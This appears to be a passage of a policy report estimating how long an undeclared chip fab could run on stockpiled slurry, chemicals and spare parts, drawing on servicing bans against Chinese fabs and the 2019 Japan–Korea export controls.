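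Clumps and large particles also sink, which leaves the liquid above them short of abrasive, so it polishes more slowly. Johl and Singh, who both worked for companies that supplied slurry or slurry equipment, explain in *Optimum process performance through better CMP slurry management* that even the most stable slurries can settle over long periods. Fabs therefore stir each drum or recirculate its contents once or twice before use. Johl and Singh warn against overmixing, because pumping forces particles together and makes new clumps, especially in fumed silica. In Entegris' test, a silica slurry circulated for 16 hours without change, but after 24 hours the count of particles above two micrometres had risen from 10,000 to 100,000. Workers would do better to leave stockpiled slurry alone and mix each container once, just before use.

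### Why a slurry must not freeze

As a polishing slurry freezes, the growing ice pushes nearly all the particles into the remaining liquid. Salts become concentrated there too, which weakens the repulsion between the particles, and they stick together. Johl and Singh warn that even brief exposure to freezing temperatures can cause irreversible clumping and gelling in some slurries. Suppliers therefore attach freeze indicators to the containers. In Entegris' temperature test, a ceria slurry chilled to –1 °C developed clumps as large as 20 micrometres and scratched wafers badly. Samples kept at 21 and 38 °C had no particles above five micrometres.

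Refrigerating slurry is also risky. Johl and Singh advise against temperatures of about 10 °C and below, although this limit varies by slurry, and against temperatures above about 45 °C. The photoresist in the reference fab's stockpile must be kept at 5 °C, so it cannot share a cold room with the slurry. Storing the two-year supply of slurry would mean heating a warehouse that holds 1,500 totes through the winter.

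### Stated shelf lives and tests on stored slurry

Published shelf lives for slurries are scarce. The American supplier Ferro (2015) gives its ceria slurry a shelf life of 12 months and describes an additive for it as stable for longer than that. Silica and metal slurries probably have similar or shorter shelf lives, since a supplier has little reason to promise more. Microbes also limit how long some slurries last. Aparece and Maxim (2021), in *Mixing and Handling Challenges with Next Gen Slurries*, note that the organic ingredients in copper slurries feed microbes, and slides on ceria slurry from NCCAVS (2016), an American industry user group, list biocides as additives that lengthen shelf life.

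Storing slurry as a concentrate and diluting it on site would take fewer totes, but Aparece and Maxim caution that concentrates separate more and may not keep as long. A planner might wrongly expect slurry concentrate to keep as well as developer concentrate does.

Hwang, Park and Kim (2024) ran the most useful storage test, reported in *The Stability Evaluation of Ceria Slurry Using Polymer Dispersants with Varying Contents*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. They kept a commercial ceria slurry for three months under four conditions and measured its particle size, initially 228 nanometres, every week.

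| Storage for three months | Particle size at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, 25 °C | 246 nm | +8% |
| 4 °C | 260 nm | +14% |
| 60 °C | 289 nm | +27% |
| Open container, 25 °C | 337 nm | +48% |

The growth in the sealed container may only reflect measurement error, because three readings of the fresh slurry ranged from 258 to 277 nanometres, a wider spread than the growth at 25 °C. In the open container, however, the particles grew by almost half and the pH dropped from 8.5 to 7.1, probably because the slurry absorbed carbon dioxide. Sealing the containers therefore matters most. Refrigeration slows the ageing of photoresist, but it didn't help the slurry. Hwang and colleagues didn't count large particles in the aged slurry or scratches on wafers polished with it, so their test doesn't show whether the slurry would still be safe for making advanced chips.

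*Storage Temperature Effects on the Slurry Health Parameters and SiO2 Removal Rates* (Othman, Babu and colleagues, 2021) describes a shorter test, in which a ceria slurry was stored for three weeks at 15, 25 and 45 °C. Particle size, acidity and most other properties returned to normal when the slurry came back to 25 °C, but the dissolved oxygen level had not recovered after six hours. Slurry stored at higher temperatures polished more slowly. Othman and colleagues suggest that oxygen attaches to the ceria and makes its surface less reactive. Slower polishing is a less serious problem than scratching, because an engineer could correct for it by polishing longer.

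Filtering could make some old slurry usable again. The first clumps to form contain a tiny share of the solids, so filtering them out removes almost no abrasive. The filter has to stop clumps of 0.7 micrometres while letting through normal particles, some of which are a third of that size. As the slurry ages further, clumps clog the filters faster and the slurry loses more abrasive. No published test seems to show how many months filtering would add.

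An operator willing to accept half the usual yield could lose only about 1.7% of the chips to scratches at each of the 41 polishing passes that Benner assumes. Ageing photoresist would also reduce yield, so if both problems occurred at once, the fab could tolerate less loss from each.

### Hydrogen peroxide at the point of use

Slurries for copper and tungsten usually contain hydrogen peroxide, which oxidises the metal so that the particles can rub it away. Peroxide breaks down into water and oxygen and also reacts with the slurry's organic ingredients. Entegris' *Synergies to Improve CMP Yield* notes that its concentration in a slurry falls over time. Suppliers therefore sell some slurries in two parts, which the fab mixes shortly before polishing, according to Aparece and Maxim. *Hyperbolic Metamaterial Filter for Angle-independent TM-Transmission in Imaging Applications* (2022) describes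 a mixture used at Cornell University's cleanroom, with 14.8 parts of a commercial copper slurry to one part of peroxide.

Peroxide should be stored apart from the slurry mainly because it decays, since it doesn't seem to make the particles clump. *Redox agent enhanced chemical mechanical polishing of thin film diamond (2018)* compared several additives in a slurry of 90-nanometre silica particles. Ferric nitrate and potassium permanganate made the particles clump, while peroxide left their size unchanged. Suppliers have tried to sell slurry with the oxidiser already mixed in, with modest results. The patent *Ready-to-Use Stable Chemical Mechanical Polishing Slurries* (2002) claims a shelf life of at least 30 days for such a product, and its chart of removal rates covers about 120 days.

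A hidden fab would therefore store slurry and peroxide separately. Cornell's mixture is about 6% peroxide. Even if every slurry in the reference fab needed that much, the peroxide would come to 47 cubic metres a year, about 1% of the volume of acids, peroxide and ammonia that the fab already has to store.

### Making slurry on site

Dry abrasive powder doesn't clump harmfully and should keep for decades. A state could store the powder and additives separately and make fresh slurry every few months. Hwang and colleagues demonstrated the basic method by heating cerium carbonate to 800 °C to turn it into ceria, then milling it in water with a polymer and fine beads for three hours. Their best mixture removed silicon dioxide at 471 nanometres a minute, the same rate as the commercial slurry, and polished slightly more evenly.

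A university chemistry department made polishing slurry with ordinary equipment, so a state could too, at least for the easier polishing steps. The difficulty is matching the defect levels and range of commercial slurries. Aparece and Maxim describe slurry making as a boutique industry, with formulas tuned to particular customers and sometimes containing a dozen or more ingredients. The fab would have to requalify a home-made slurry for each type of layer it polishes, and do so before the cut-off, while the original slurries were still available for comparison.

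### Polishing pads

A polishing pad is a disc of polyurethane foam or a similar plastic, about 75 centimetres across, glued to a rotating table. During use, a second disc studded with diamond grit roughens the pad and wears it down. At an assumed 1,000 passes per pad, the reference fab's 205,000 passes a month would use up 205 pads, or about 4,900 in two years. At four millimetres each, those would form 20 stacks a metre high.

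Pads wear predictably, so a state can buy enough of them, but some could still spoil in storage. Polyurethane can absorb moisture and slowly break down, and the glue on the back can dry out or lose its grip. Sealed packaging in a cool, dry room should slow both. Public figures on how long stored pads last are hard to find, so the estimate below is a guess based on how similar plastics and adhesives behave. Workers could put new glue on an old pad, and they would usually notice a failure before a wafer was at risk, because a loose pad lifts visibly.

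### Acids, ammonia and isopropanol

Suppliers publish few shelf lives for chip-grade sulphuric acid, hydrofluoric acid, ammonia solution or isopropanol, so the estimates for these liquids rest mainly on general chemistry. Sulphuric and hydrofluoric acid don't decompose in a sealed container, but concentrated sulphuric acid absorbs water from the air if left open. Ammonia solution weakens as ammonia gas escapes, mostly when workers open the container. Isopropanol can form traces of acetone and peroxides when exposed to air and light. A fab can measure and correct for each of these changes, or replace the air in the container with nitrogen.

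Contamination from the container is harder to avoid. Lab Pro's *What Is the Difference Between Hydrogen Peroxide 30 and 35* gives a range for dissolved metals in ultrapure peroxide from a few parts per billion down to parts per trillion. Suppose the limit for one metal is 100 parts per trillion (the actual limit varies by grade). A one-cubic-metre tote of peroxide weighs 1.1 tonnes, so 0.11 milligrams of that metal, about the weight of a small grain of sand, would bring it to the limit. The tote's walls, valves and seals would only have to release that much over two years.

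The planned tank farm is better for purity than drums, provided the tanks have clean plastic linings, because large tanks have less wall for each cubic metre of liquid. A tote has about six square metres of wall per cubic metre and a 200-litre drum about ten, but a 200-cubic-metre tank has about one. If each square metre of wall gives off the same amount of metal, each litre in the tank collects a sixth as much as a litre in the tote. However, one bad tank spoils 200 cubic metres, so the operator would want to test samples from every tank before connecting it to the fab.

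### Hydrogen peroxide in storage

Peroxide is the one bulk liquid in the stockpile that certainly decays. According to Utah State University's *Storage of Hydrogen Peroxide*, it breaks down continuously into water and oxygen, though very slowly in approved, uncontaminated containers. Metals such as iron speed up the reaction, so metal leaching from a container both contaminates the peroxide and shortens its life. Industrial peroxide often contains stabilisers that slow the breakdown, but Lab Pro notes that the purest chip grades are made without them.

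Evonik gives two peroxide grades for chip plants, *PERTRONIC® 600 G1* and *PERTRONIC® 500 G2*, a shelf life of 12 months from production in the original sealed plastic packaging. Sigma-Aldrich gives about two years for a semiconductor-grade peroxide that customers keep at 2–8 °C. Refrigeration may not explain the whole difference, because the products are different.

Weaker peroxide is still useful. If a fifth of the peroxide in a 30% solution decomposed, the fab would need a quarter more solution to get the same amount. The oxygen released is a bigger problem. If 1% of the peroxide in a tote breaks down, it releases about 1.2 cubic metres of gas, more than the volume of the tote, and Utah State University warns that pressure can become high in an unvented container. The containers therefore need vents that let gas out without letting dust in. Workers must also never pour unused peroxide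 back into the container, since a trace of dirt can speed up decomposition in all of it.

### Purifying old stock

A fab could restore most of these liquids on site. Distillation leaves metals behind, and TSMC and its suppliers already use it to recover isopropanol. Sulphuric acid is harder to distil because it boils above 300 °C. Hydrofluoric acid attacks glass, so it needs a still made of fluorinated plastic or another resistant material. Ammonia is easier to restore because the operator can drive the gas out of old solution, filter it, and dissolve it in fresh ultrapure water. Peroxide is dangerous to distil at high concentrations, but Sigma-Aldrich mentions published work on purifying it by reverse osmosis, which pushes the liquid through a membrane that holds back the metals.

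The reference fab uses about 17 tonnes of acids, peroxide and ammonia a day, so repurifying all of it would take a small chemical works running continuously, with its own parts and filters to stockpile. A state with a chemical industry could more simply keep buying industrial-grade sulphuric acid, ammonia and peroxide, which fertiliser plants, paper mills and many other factories also use, and purify them in the same plant. The stockpile would then only have to last until the plant worked reliably. The supply of hydrofluoric acid is the least certain, and South Korea's shortage of hydrogen fluoride in 2019 is the best-known case of a fab chemical suddenly becoming hard to buy.

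### The first of these to fail

The estimates below are this report's own and measure time from the date of manufacture. They assume sealed containers in dry rooms at a steady temperature, with peroxide kept cool. The low figures use the shortest shelf life suppliers state, or 12 months where they publish none. The central figures for liquids other than peroxide assume that contamination builds up slowly enough for filtering or testing to handle it.

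| Material | Stated shelf life | What ends the supply | Usable life, low / central / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished wafers | None, though one supplier advises 18 months | Dirt or roughness that cleaning cannot remove | 18 / 60 / 120 months |
| Epitaxial wafers | Rarely published | The same, without the option of repolishing | 18 / 48 / 120 months |
| Ready-made slurry, without peroxide | 12 months for one ceria slurry | Clumps that scratch | 12 / 18 / 30 months |
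| Polishing pads | Rarely published | Ageing glue and plastic | 12 / 36 / 60 months |
| Hydrogen peroxide | 12 months, or about 24 refrigerated | Decomposition, metals | 12 / 24 / 36 months |
| Ammonia solution | Rarely published | Loss of gas, metals | 12 / 24 / 36 months |
| Sulphuric acid, hydrofluoric acid, isopropanol | Rarely published | Metals from the container | 12 / 36 / 60 months |

If the state has compressed its helium, ready-made slurry has the shortest central estimate of any stockpiled material, at 18 months. It would stop the fab about six months before the ArF photoresist did. The estimate assumes that slurry lasts 1.5 times its stated shelf life, compared with twice for ArF resist, because cold storage does not help slurry and nobody has published evidence that old slurry still polishes without scratching. A state that had learned to make its own slurry would avoid this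 limit. Without that ability, it would discover the limit only when scratch counts began to rise.

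## Spare parts and machine servicing

A fab with fresh slurry and photoresist still stops if its machines break down. Its operator can calculate how many spares to buy for parts that wear steadily, but for parts that fail at random can only store enough to make a shortage unlikely. Repairs also need people who know the machines. In ordinary fabs, many of these people work for the machines' manufacturers, and the operator of an undeclared fab could not call them without revealing the fab.

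### Parts that wear on a schedule

Inside an etching machine, a focus ring of quartz, silicon or silicon carbide surrounds the wafer. It evens out the electric field so that the plasma etches the wafer's edge at about the same rate as its centre. *Effects of the focus ring on uniformity in capacitively coupled plasma etching*, a conference abstract, calls the ring a consumable that the plasma easily erodes. Wear first spoils the chips near the wafer's edge. Precise Ceramic, a parts supplier, warns that the wear may go unnoticed until a fab has to scrap edge chips from thousands of wafers.

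Fabs measure this wear in RF hours, the time that radio-frequency power sustains the plasma. Tuguan Semiconductor's *Fused Quartz*, a supplier's guide, lists the life of a quartz ring as 100–200 RF hours in metal etching, 200–400 in silicon etching and 300–600 in oxide etching. Rings in chemical vapour deposition last 500–1,000 hours.

If each wafer in the reference fab goes through 100 plasma etches of two minutes each (both numbers are guesses), the fab's 5,000 wafers a month take about 17,000 RF hours. If a ring lasts 300 hours, the fab uses 56 a month, or about 1,300 in two years. Precise Ceramic's illustrative figure of 20 quartz rings per 100,000 wafers gives 100 a month, or 2,400 in two years, if each etch counts as one wafer. Packed in ten-litre boxes, 2,400 rings would fit in one small shipping container.

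The fab would need to stockpile fewer rings if it used harder ones. In an example on a Precise Ceramic page, two silicon carbide rings replace 20 quartz ones, but the page promotes silicon carbide, so the real reduction may be smaller. The fab would also have to requalify each etching step with the new ring.

Cleaning extends the life of some parts. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* suggests running an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every ten hours of processing. Technicians eventually have to open the chamber and wipe it down too, and they sometimes swap in clean parts and wash the dirty ones elsewhere. Two sets of a washable part can therefore last through many cleanings. Each opening also wears the seals, so a fab needs plenty of spare seals.

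The lasers in DUV lithography machines also wear out predictably, because each pulse erodes the electrodes in the chamber that produces the light. A modern laser fires roughly 40,000 pulses per wafer exposure, and a chamber lasts roughly 30 billion pulses. At those rates, the reference fab's 400,000 exposures a month would take 16 billion pulses a month and use up about 13 chambers in two years. The chambers are expensive, but 13 would fit in a storeroom. Polishing pads wear about as steadily as rings.

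### Parts that fail without warning

Vacuum pumps, power supplies, sensors and wafer stages (the moving tables that carry wafers under the lens) do not fail on a fixed schedule. A pump can seize when powder from a deposition chamber builds up inside it. Pumps often run hot or draw more current before they fail, which gives an engineer time to act, but a power supply can stop without warning.

Some parts become useless long before they break. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), a former export-control official's testimony to the US Congress, explains that a DUV machine must keep a fast-moving wafer and mask aligned to within a few nanometres. If a stage drifts slightly more than that, it still moves, but the layers the machine prints no longer line up.

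Losing one etching chamber rarely matters much, because the reference fab needs around 50 of them if each runs its plasma for about 330 hours a month. Losing a lithography machine, or scanner, matters more. If half of the 80 mask layers need ArF immersion and each immersion scanner manages 80,000 exposures a month, the fab needs the capacity of two and a half scanners, so it would have three. Output would drop by a fifth if one failed and by 60% if two failed.

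### Parts that age on the shelf

Metal, quartz and ceramic parts keep indefinitely if they stay clean and dry. Rubber seals slowly harden, but the fluorinated rubbers common in etching chambers usually keep for about ten years in sealed bags away from light. Grease in pumps and bearings can separate or stiffen. Some capacitors in power supplies weaken after years without voltage, so technicians should switch on stored units occasionally.

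Batteries age fastest. The lead-acid batteries in backup power systems last about three to five years and need recharging every few months even when unused. The small lithium batteries in some control units last longer, but the units can lose their settings when these batteries die. Copying every machine's settings before the cut-off would allow an operator to restore them.

The ring intervals below are Tuguan's. The other figures are rough engineering estimates.

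| Part | Usual cause of failure | Replacement interval | Ageing in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz rings, etching | Plasma erosion | 100–600 RF hours | None |
| Quartz rings, deposition | Plasma and deposits | 500–1,000 RF hours | None |
| Laser chambers | Electrode wear | About 30 billion pulses | Slight if sealed |
| Chamber seals | Plasma, heat, opening the chamber | Months | About 10 years |
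| Vacuum pumps | Powder, corrosion, worn bearings | 1–5 years, irregular | Grease and seals, over several years |
| Power supplies, sensors | Sudden electronic faults | Several years, irregular | Capacitors, over several years |
| Wafer stages | Motors, position sensors | Many years, irregular | Slight |
| Backup batteries | Loss of capacity | 3–10 years | Similar to ageing in use |

### How many spares to store

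If a fab has *n* copies of a part in service, each with a mean life of θ months, it should expect *m* = *nt*/θ failures over *t* months. If a part is equally likely to fail in any month, and one failure doesn't cause another, the actual number of failures roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* failures is then e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, and the chance that *s* spares are enough is the sum of those probabilities for *k* from 0 to *s*.

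With 10 parts in service, a mean life of 20 months and a period of 12 months, *m* is 10 × 12 / 20 = 6. Six spares would be enough 61% of the time, and ten would be enough about 95% of the time.

A machine can stop when any one of its many part types runs out. If 10 spares give each of 100 independent part types a 95% chance of lasting, the chance that none runs short is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a 99.95% chance for each type, which takes 15 spares of each instead of 10.

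The same calculation for longer periods, still with 10 parts in service and a mean life of 20 months, gives these numbers:

| Period | Expected failures per type | Spares for 95% on one type | Spares of each for 95% across 100 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 24 months | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| 36 months | 18 | 25 | 33 |

Doubling the period from 12 to 24 months takes only two-thirds more spares, because chance variation is proportionally smaller when the numbers are larger. Parts that rarely fail are proportionally much harder to cover. A fab with one copy of a module whose mean life is ten years should expect 0.2 failures in 24 months and has an 82% chance of needing no spare. A 99.95% chance of having enough spares would still require three, which might cost millions of dollars each and would probably go unused.

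A wrong estimate of mean life is a bigger risk than random variation in when parts fail. If the parts in the 12-month example last 15 months on average instead of 20, a stock of 15 of each part gives a 44% chance of no shortage instead of 95%. A machine's maker knows the true failure rates because it services machines all over the world. A state could estimate them from maintenance records at its declared fabs, which contain less data but are far better than a guess.

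The Poisson model also assumes that failures are independent, but a power cut could destroy dozens of power supplies in one night, and a faulty batch of spares could fail together. Rings and laser chambers wear more regularly than the model assumes, so they need a smaller margin of spares.

### Idle machines and stripping for parts

An idle machine can take over from a broken one. It also contains a working copy of every part, including those nobody thought to stock.

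If a fab had ten identical machines, each containing one of each of the 100 part types above, and ten spares of each type, after 12 months it would be short of about eight parts in total, on average. If each missing part stopped a different machine, only two would still be running. But engineers can take parts from one stopped machine to repair the others. The number of machines lost then equals the largest shortage of any single part type, which averages about three, so about seven would still run. This assumes that parts survive removal and work in another machine.

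Stripping idle machines for parts helps even more with scanners, because a fab has few of them and their modules are expensive. Suppose a scanner has 20 major modules, each with a mean life of ten years, and the reference fab owns two idle scanners besides the three it uses. The two idle machines would have about a 63% chance of supplying every replacement needed over 24 months. Adding one boxed spare of each module raises that to about 93%. Some parts may be harder to transfer, because engineers adjust a lens and its sensors to work together in one machine.

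A state that was already building a fab could afford two extra scanners. In *Lithography War* (2026), the lithography engineer @lithos_graphein values China's roughly 350 immersion scanners at over $25 billion, or about $70 million each. Two more would add about $140 million to a plant that costs at least $10 billion. McGuire reports that Chinese companies bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. According to the Dutch news article *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026), the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

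### What Chinese fabs have done since October 2022

The closest real test of running a fab without support from equipment makers began in October 2022, when the United States barred its citizens and companies from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs. McGuire says American companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, stopped all on-site and remote support there. These three companies make much of the world's etching, deposition and inspection equipment.

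The fabs kept running, and SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process reached volume production the following year. McGuire reports that SMIC South, the company's most advanced fab, has continued to operate, expand and improve its yields.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cut-off was incomplete. Japanese and Dutch companies kept engineers on site, including at SMIC and Huawei. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) found that American companies could still legally supply restricted fabs from factories in Malaysia and Singapore, as long as no American took part in making, installing or servicing the machines. The United States closed that route in December 2024. Fabs could also have a machine delivered to an unrestricted plant and then move it to a restricted one next door. So for about two years, some fabs that had supposedly lost American support could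 still get American machines, and probably parts for them.

Losses caused by the servicing ban are hard to separate from those with other causes. McGuire says that China's best chipmaking fell from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three, and has stalled at 7 nanometres. That decline reflects the ban on EUV machines and other controls as well as the loss of servicing, and he gives no figure for the output or yield lost to the servicing ban alone. Patel and colleagues report rumours of poor yields on large chips, which could have many causes.

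Forecasts of how soon fabs would suffer if servicing stopped completely range from six months to several years. Patel and colleagues expect existing fabs to be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months" if Washington controlled every machine with any American content. IO+ reports, without naming a source, that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, supports a ban and says it could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years".

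These forecasts are partly about different things. Patel and colleagues describe whole fabs that lose many suppliers at once, IO+ describes a decline in yield, and FDD Action describes what happens to lithography machines. Patel and colleagues and FDD Action also wanted tighter controls, which gave them reason to expect a large effect. None of the three explains how they reached their figure, and none considers a fab that spent years preparing.

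Accounts differ on how often lithography machines need maintenance. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) says they need it constantly. Lithos Graphien's *Lithography* (2024), whose anonymous author is probably the same engineer as @lithos_graphein, says that ASML's immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a part. The second account is more specific and comes from someone who has worked with the machines. It still says that each scanner becomes an "idle boat anchor" once spare parts run out.

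### Second-hand and local parts

Chinese fabs have found parts outside official channels. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says they have bought second-hand wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems, some of them from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. According to the extract in Chip Briefing's newsletter *Weekly*, the main target is the Twinscan NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner that many Chinese fabs use for 7-nanometre chips.

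The fabs did this to improve their machines, but it also suggests that they could repair them. Fitting a better stage is probably at least as hard as replacing a broken one with the same model. The evidence is limited because ASML was still maintaining the machines, and its engineers may have kept the rest of each scanner in good order.

A Reuters investigation quoted by Chip Briefing found that China had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen with the help of parts salvaged from older ASML machines. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that the former ASML engineers who built it worked under false names. The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. Salvage can therefore supply difficult components, but assembling them into a machine that prints reliably takes much longer.

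A scanner can last for decades despite wear if someone supplies parts. Powers (2023), writing for ASML, says that about 95% of the company's PAS 5500 machines, or roughly 1,800, were still in use. ASML refurbishes around 30 old systems a year and sells refurbished parts for others. PAS 5500 machines handle smaller wafers than the reference fab's, so the fab could use few of their parts.

Simpler parts are easier to replace locally. McGuire notes that makers often design machines to accept competing components from several vendors, and that Japanese and other allied companies can still sell most of these components to Chinese toolmakers. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, agrees that many specialised components remain uncontrolled. For some etching work, a state could replace the whole machine with a local one. Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai company AMEC to take over the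 Chinese market for more mature types of etcher, and report that Chinese fabs often install local machines beside foreign ones to compare their results.

Local substitutes exist for only some of a fab's equipment and parts. McGuire judges that a Chinese fab using only domestic equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nanometres, a technology from 2004. He also says that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies supply 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. A fab must requalify every substitute part, and a part that works in one etching step may fail in another.

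### The maker's engineers and software

A technician can change a ring with ordinary tools and a procedure. Replacing a wafer stage or lens element also requires realigning the machine, which the maker's engineers know best how to do. ASML had staff working inside Chinese customers' fabs in 2024, its finance chief confirmed in an earnings call reported by TrendForce. ASML's *Customer support* describes using diagnostics and predictive methods to fix faults before they stop a machine. Without those methods, an operator would find more faults only after they had stopped production, and would take longer to trace them.

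McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. @lithos_graphein disagrees about the longer term. The scanners produce data that the fabs running them cannot see, and ASML uses it to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein expects that if ASML left, a Chinese toolmaker would gain access to that data, service the machines and eventually copy them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that ASML wants to keep control of its machines in China so that sensitive information does not leak.

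Both views may be right, on different timescales. A fab that loses ASML's engineers overnight could struggle for months while its own staff learn the machines. A state that had 350 scanners, years to study them and former ASML engineers in its employ would have a much better chance of keeping them running. An undeclared fab would do best if its repair crew had practised in declared fabs while the makers' engineers were still there.

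Lithos Graphien explains that software drove many of ASML's past improvements in overlay, the accuracy with which one layer lines up with another. ASML could therefore downgrade a scanner by sending it a remote update. One reader of the article doubted that the downgrade would last long, since Chinese engineers could probably restore the old settings. A hidden fab could avoid the risk by keeping its scanners off the network, but they would then never receive another update.

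Taking a scanner offline may attract attention, however. Lithos Graphien claims that no Chinese company can run these scanners secretly, because ASML accounts for every one and monitors it from the factory. Silicon Canals cites reports that ASML's systems detect when an EUV machine loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without the company's help. ASML may monitor older DUV machines less closely. Ball says that Chinese companies stockpile DUV machines or divert them to more advanced production lines after import. If he is right, ASML's records have not stopped companies from moving machines.

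The reference fab has no EUV machines, which makes repairs easier. Silicon Canals reports that the light-collecting mirror in an EUV machine needs replacing about once a year, with ASML engineers present.

### Servicing rules in late 2026

The American ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs remains in force, and the dispute is now about Dutch and Japanese companies. In 2024 the Dutch government reportedly planned to let ASML's export licences for some scanner parts expire at the end of the year, and Lithos Graphien expected Chinese companies to stockpile key parts before then. No full servicing ban followed. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML may still do basic maintenance but may not improve a machine's performance beyond narrow limits.

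The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go much further. The House text, *MATCH Act* (2026), would direct American officials to press allied governments to require licences for servicing at listed fabs, and to refuse those licences. The Senate bill contains the same provision. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, the limits would cover all fabs run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to comply before Washington acted on its own.

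Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that a House revision softened part of the bill but left its restrictions on immersion machines unchanged. By late November 2026 the bill was attached to the Senate's defence bill, and @lithos_graphein says the Senate version would end servicing of immersion scanners in China. The Dutch government had formally rejected the bill a few days earlier, according to IO+.

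The MATCH Act would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for more than 300 DUV machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If the ban takes effect, it will test how long fabs can run without ASML. ASML earns $1–1.5 billion a year from servicing these machines, or at most $5 million per machine. At that rate, two years of servicing for three scanners would cost no more than $30 million, so a state building a secret fab would run short of parts and expertise long before it ran short of money.

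### How long the machines could run

Forecasts for fabs that lose the machine makers' support suggest that an unprepared fab would run for roughly six to 18 months. Preparation could extend this considerably. An operator might buy 33 spares of each part type, enough to cover 36 months with 95% confidence if the parts last 20 months on average. If they last only 15 months, failures come a third faster and the stock lasts 27 months at the same confidence.

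The table uses that as the central estimate for a prepared fab. The low estimate, 12 months, assumes the fab's engineers cannot keep the scanners aligned without ASML, however many parts they have. The high estimate, 48 months, assumes parts last as long as planned and the operator strips idle machines and accepts lower output. All of these figures are rough and come from the arithmetic and forecasts above.

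| Preparation before the cut-off | Running time, low / central / high |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spares only, no outside service | 6 / 12 / 18 months |
| Three years of spares, two extra immersion scanners, trained repair crew | 12 / 27 / 48 months |

Neither row counts parts that the state might buy for its declared fabs and pass on to the undeclared one. Lithos Graphien expects most spare parts to fit both the scanners that China may buy and those it may not, so even a declared fab making older chips could order them. The reference fab's three immersion scanners would add less than 1% to the demand for parts from China's other 350.

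## What supply cuts have shown about fab inventories

Several supply cuts since 2019 give some idea of how long commercial fabs' stocks last. Japan restricted exports of three chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted neon and helium supplies in 2022, and attacks on Qatar's gas plants removed about 30% of the world's helium in March 2026. During these cuts, chipmakers and people close to them reported having one to six months of stock. Chip production continued in 2019 and 2026, mainly because the fabs could still buy materials, which an undeclared fab could not.

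### Japan's export controls of 2019

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for every shipment of three chemicals to South Korea: photoresist, fluorinated polyimide (a plastic used in displays) and hydrogen fluoride, which forms hydrofluoric acid in water. Japan cited national security, but the decision followed a South Korean court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans they had forced to work in the 1940s.

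Shilov (2019), in *LG Display & SK Hynix Looking to Diversify Industrial Suppliers*, reported that Korean producers usually kept only one to two months' worth of these materials because they are toxic and hard to store. A licence could take up to three months, so a company with two months' stock risked a month idle. An SK Hynix executive told investors the company was buying what it could but "cannot rule out production disruption" if the controls dragged on.

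*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) finds that Japan never blocked a shipment. Korean companies could not know that in advance and rushed to buy resist. Resist imports from Japan rose 92% in the month of the announcement. Two months later they dropped by 66% and stayed low for about half a year. They averaged 99% of their earlier level from July to December, so the rush brought forward about one month's purchases, and the companies had probably used up the surplus by the end of the year.

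Samsung went further and, according to Kim, bought six to ten months' worth of resist from a Belgian supplier owned by the Japanese company JSR. Japan's resist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, so Kim treats the purchase as a way around the controls. Suppliers mostly guarantee resist for about a year, so if Samsung took it all in one delivery, the last bottles would have been close to expiry when the fab opened them.

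Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimate that the controls cut Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 87.9%, while exports of resist and polyimide did not fall significantly. Korean companies faced more paperwork and an uncertain supply, so they turned to other suppliers. Makioka and Zhang also find that Korean firms' domestic production rose after the controls, so the loss of Japanese hydrogen fluoride does not seem to have held it back.

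According to Kim's figures, Japan supplied 42.8% of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports before the dispute. Over the following 18 months it sent 12% as much as before, which was 10.9% of the total. Total imports must therefore have fallen to about 47% of their old level (0.12 × 42.8 / 10.9). Korean suppliers probably filled most of the gap, although the fabs may also have used less. The customs category mixes industrial and chip-grade material, so the estimate is rough. In 2018 the average price was under $2 a kilogram from Japan or China but $144 from Belgium.

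Fabs with a month or two of hydrogen fluoride in stock lost more than 80% of their Japanese supply almost at once, but kept running because other producers could make the chemical. The case is therefore better evidence about substitution than about inventories. An undeclared fab could replace lost supply this way only if its own country had a producer that inspectors were not watching.

### Why companies stored resist and replaced hydrogen fluoride

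Kim built a model to explain the difference. In it, a producer chooses where to buy each input and how much of it to store. The Japanese controls give the producer a reason to store more Japanese material, because Japan might refuse a licence, and a reason to buy from another country instead, because of the extra paperwork.

Whether companies stockpiled an input or switched suppliers depended mainly on how much of it had come from Japan. Excluding imports from Belgium, Japan supplied about 94% of imported resist, so companies had no alternative and stockpiled it. Japan supplied less than half of the hydrogen fluoride, so they switched to other suppliers. Polyimide fell in between, and companies did a little of both.

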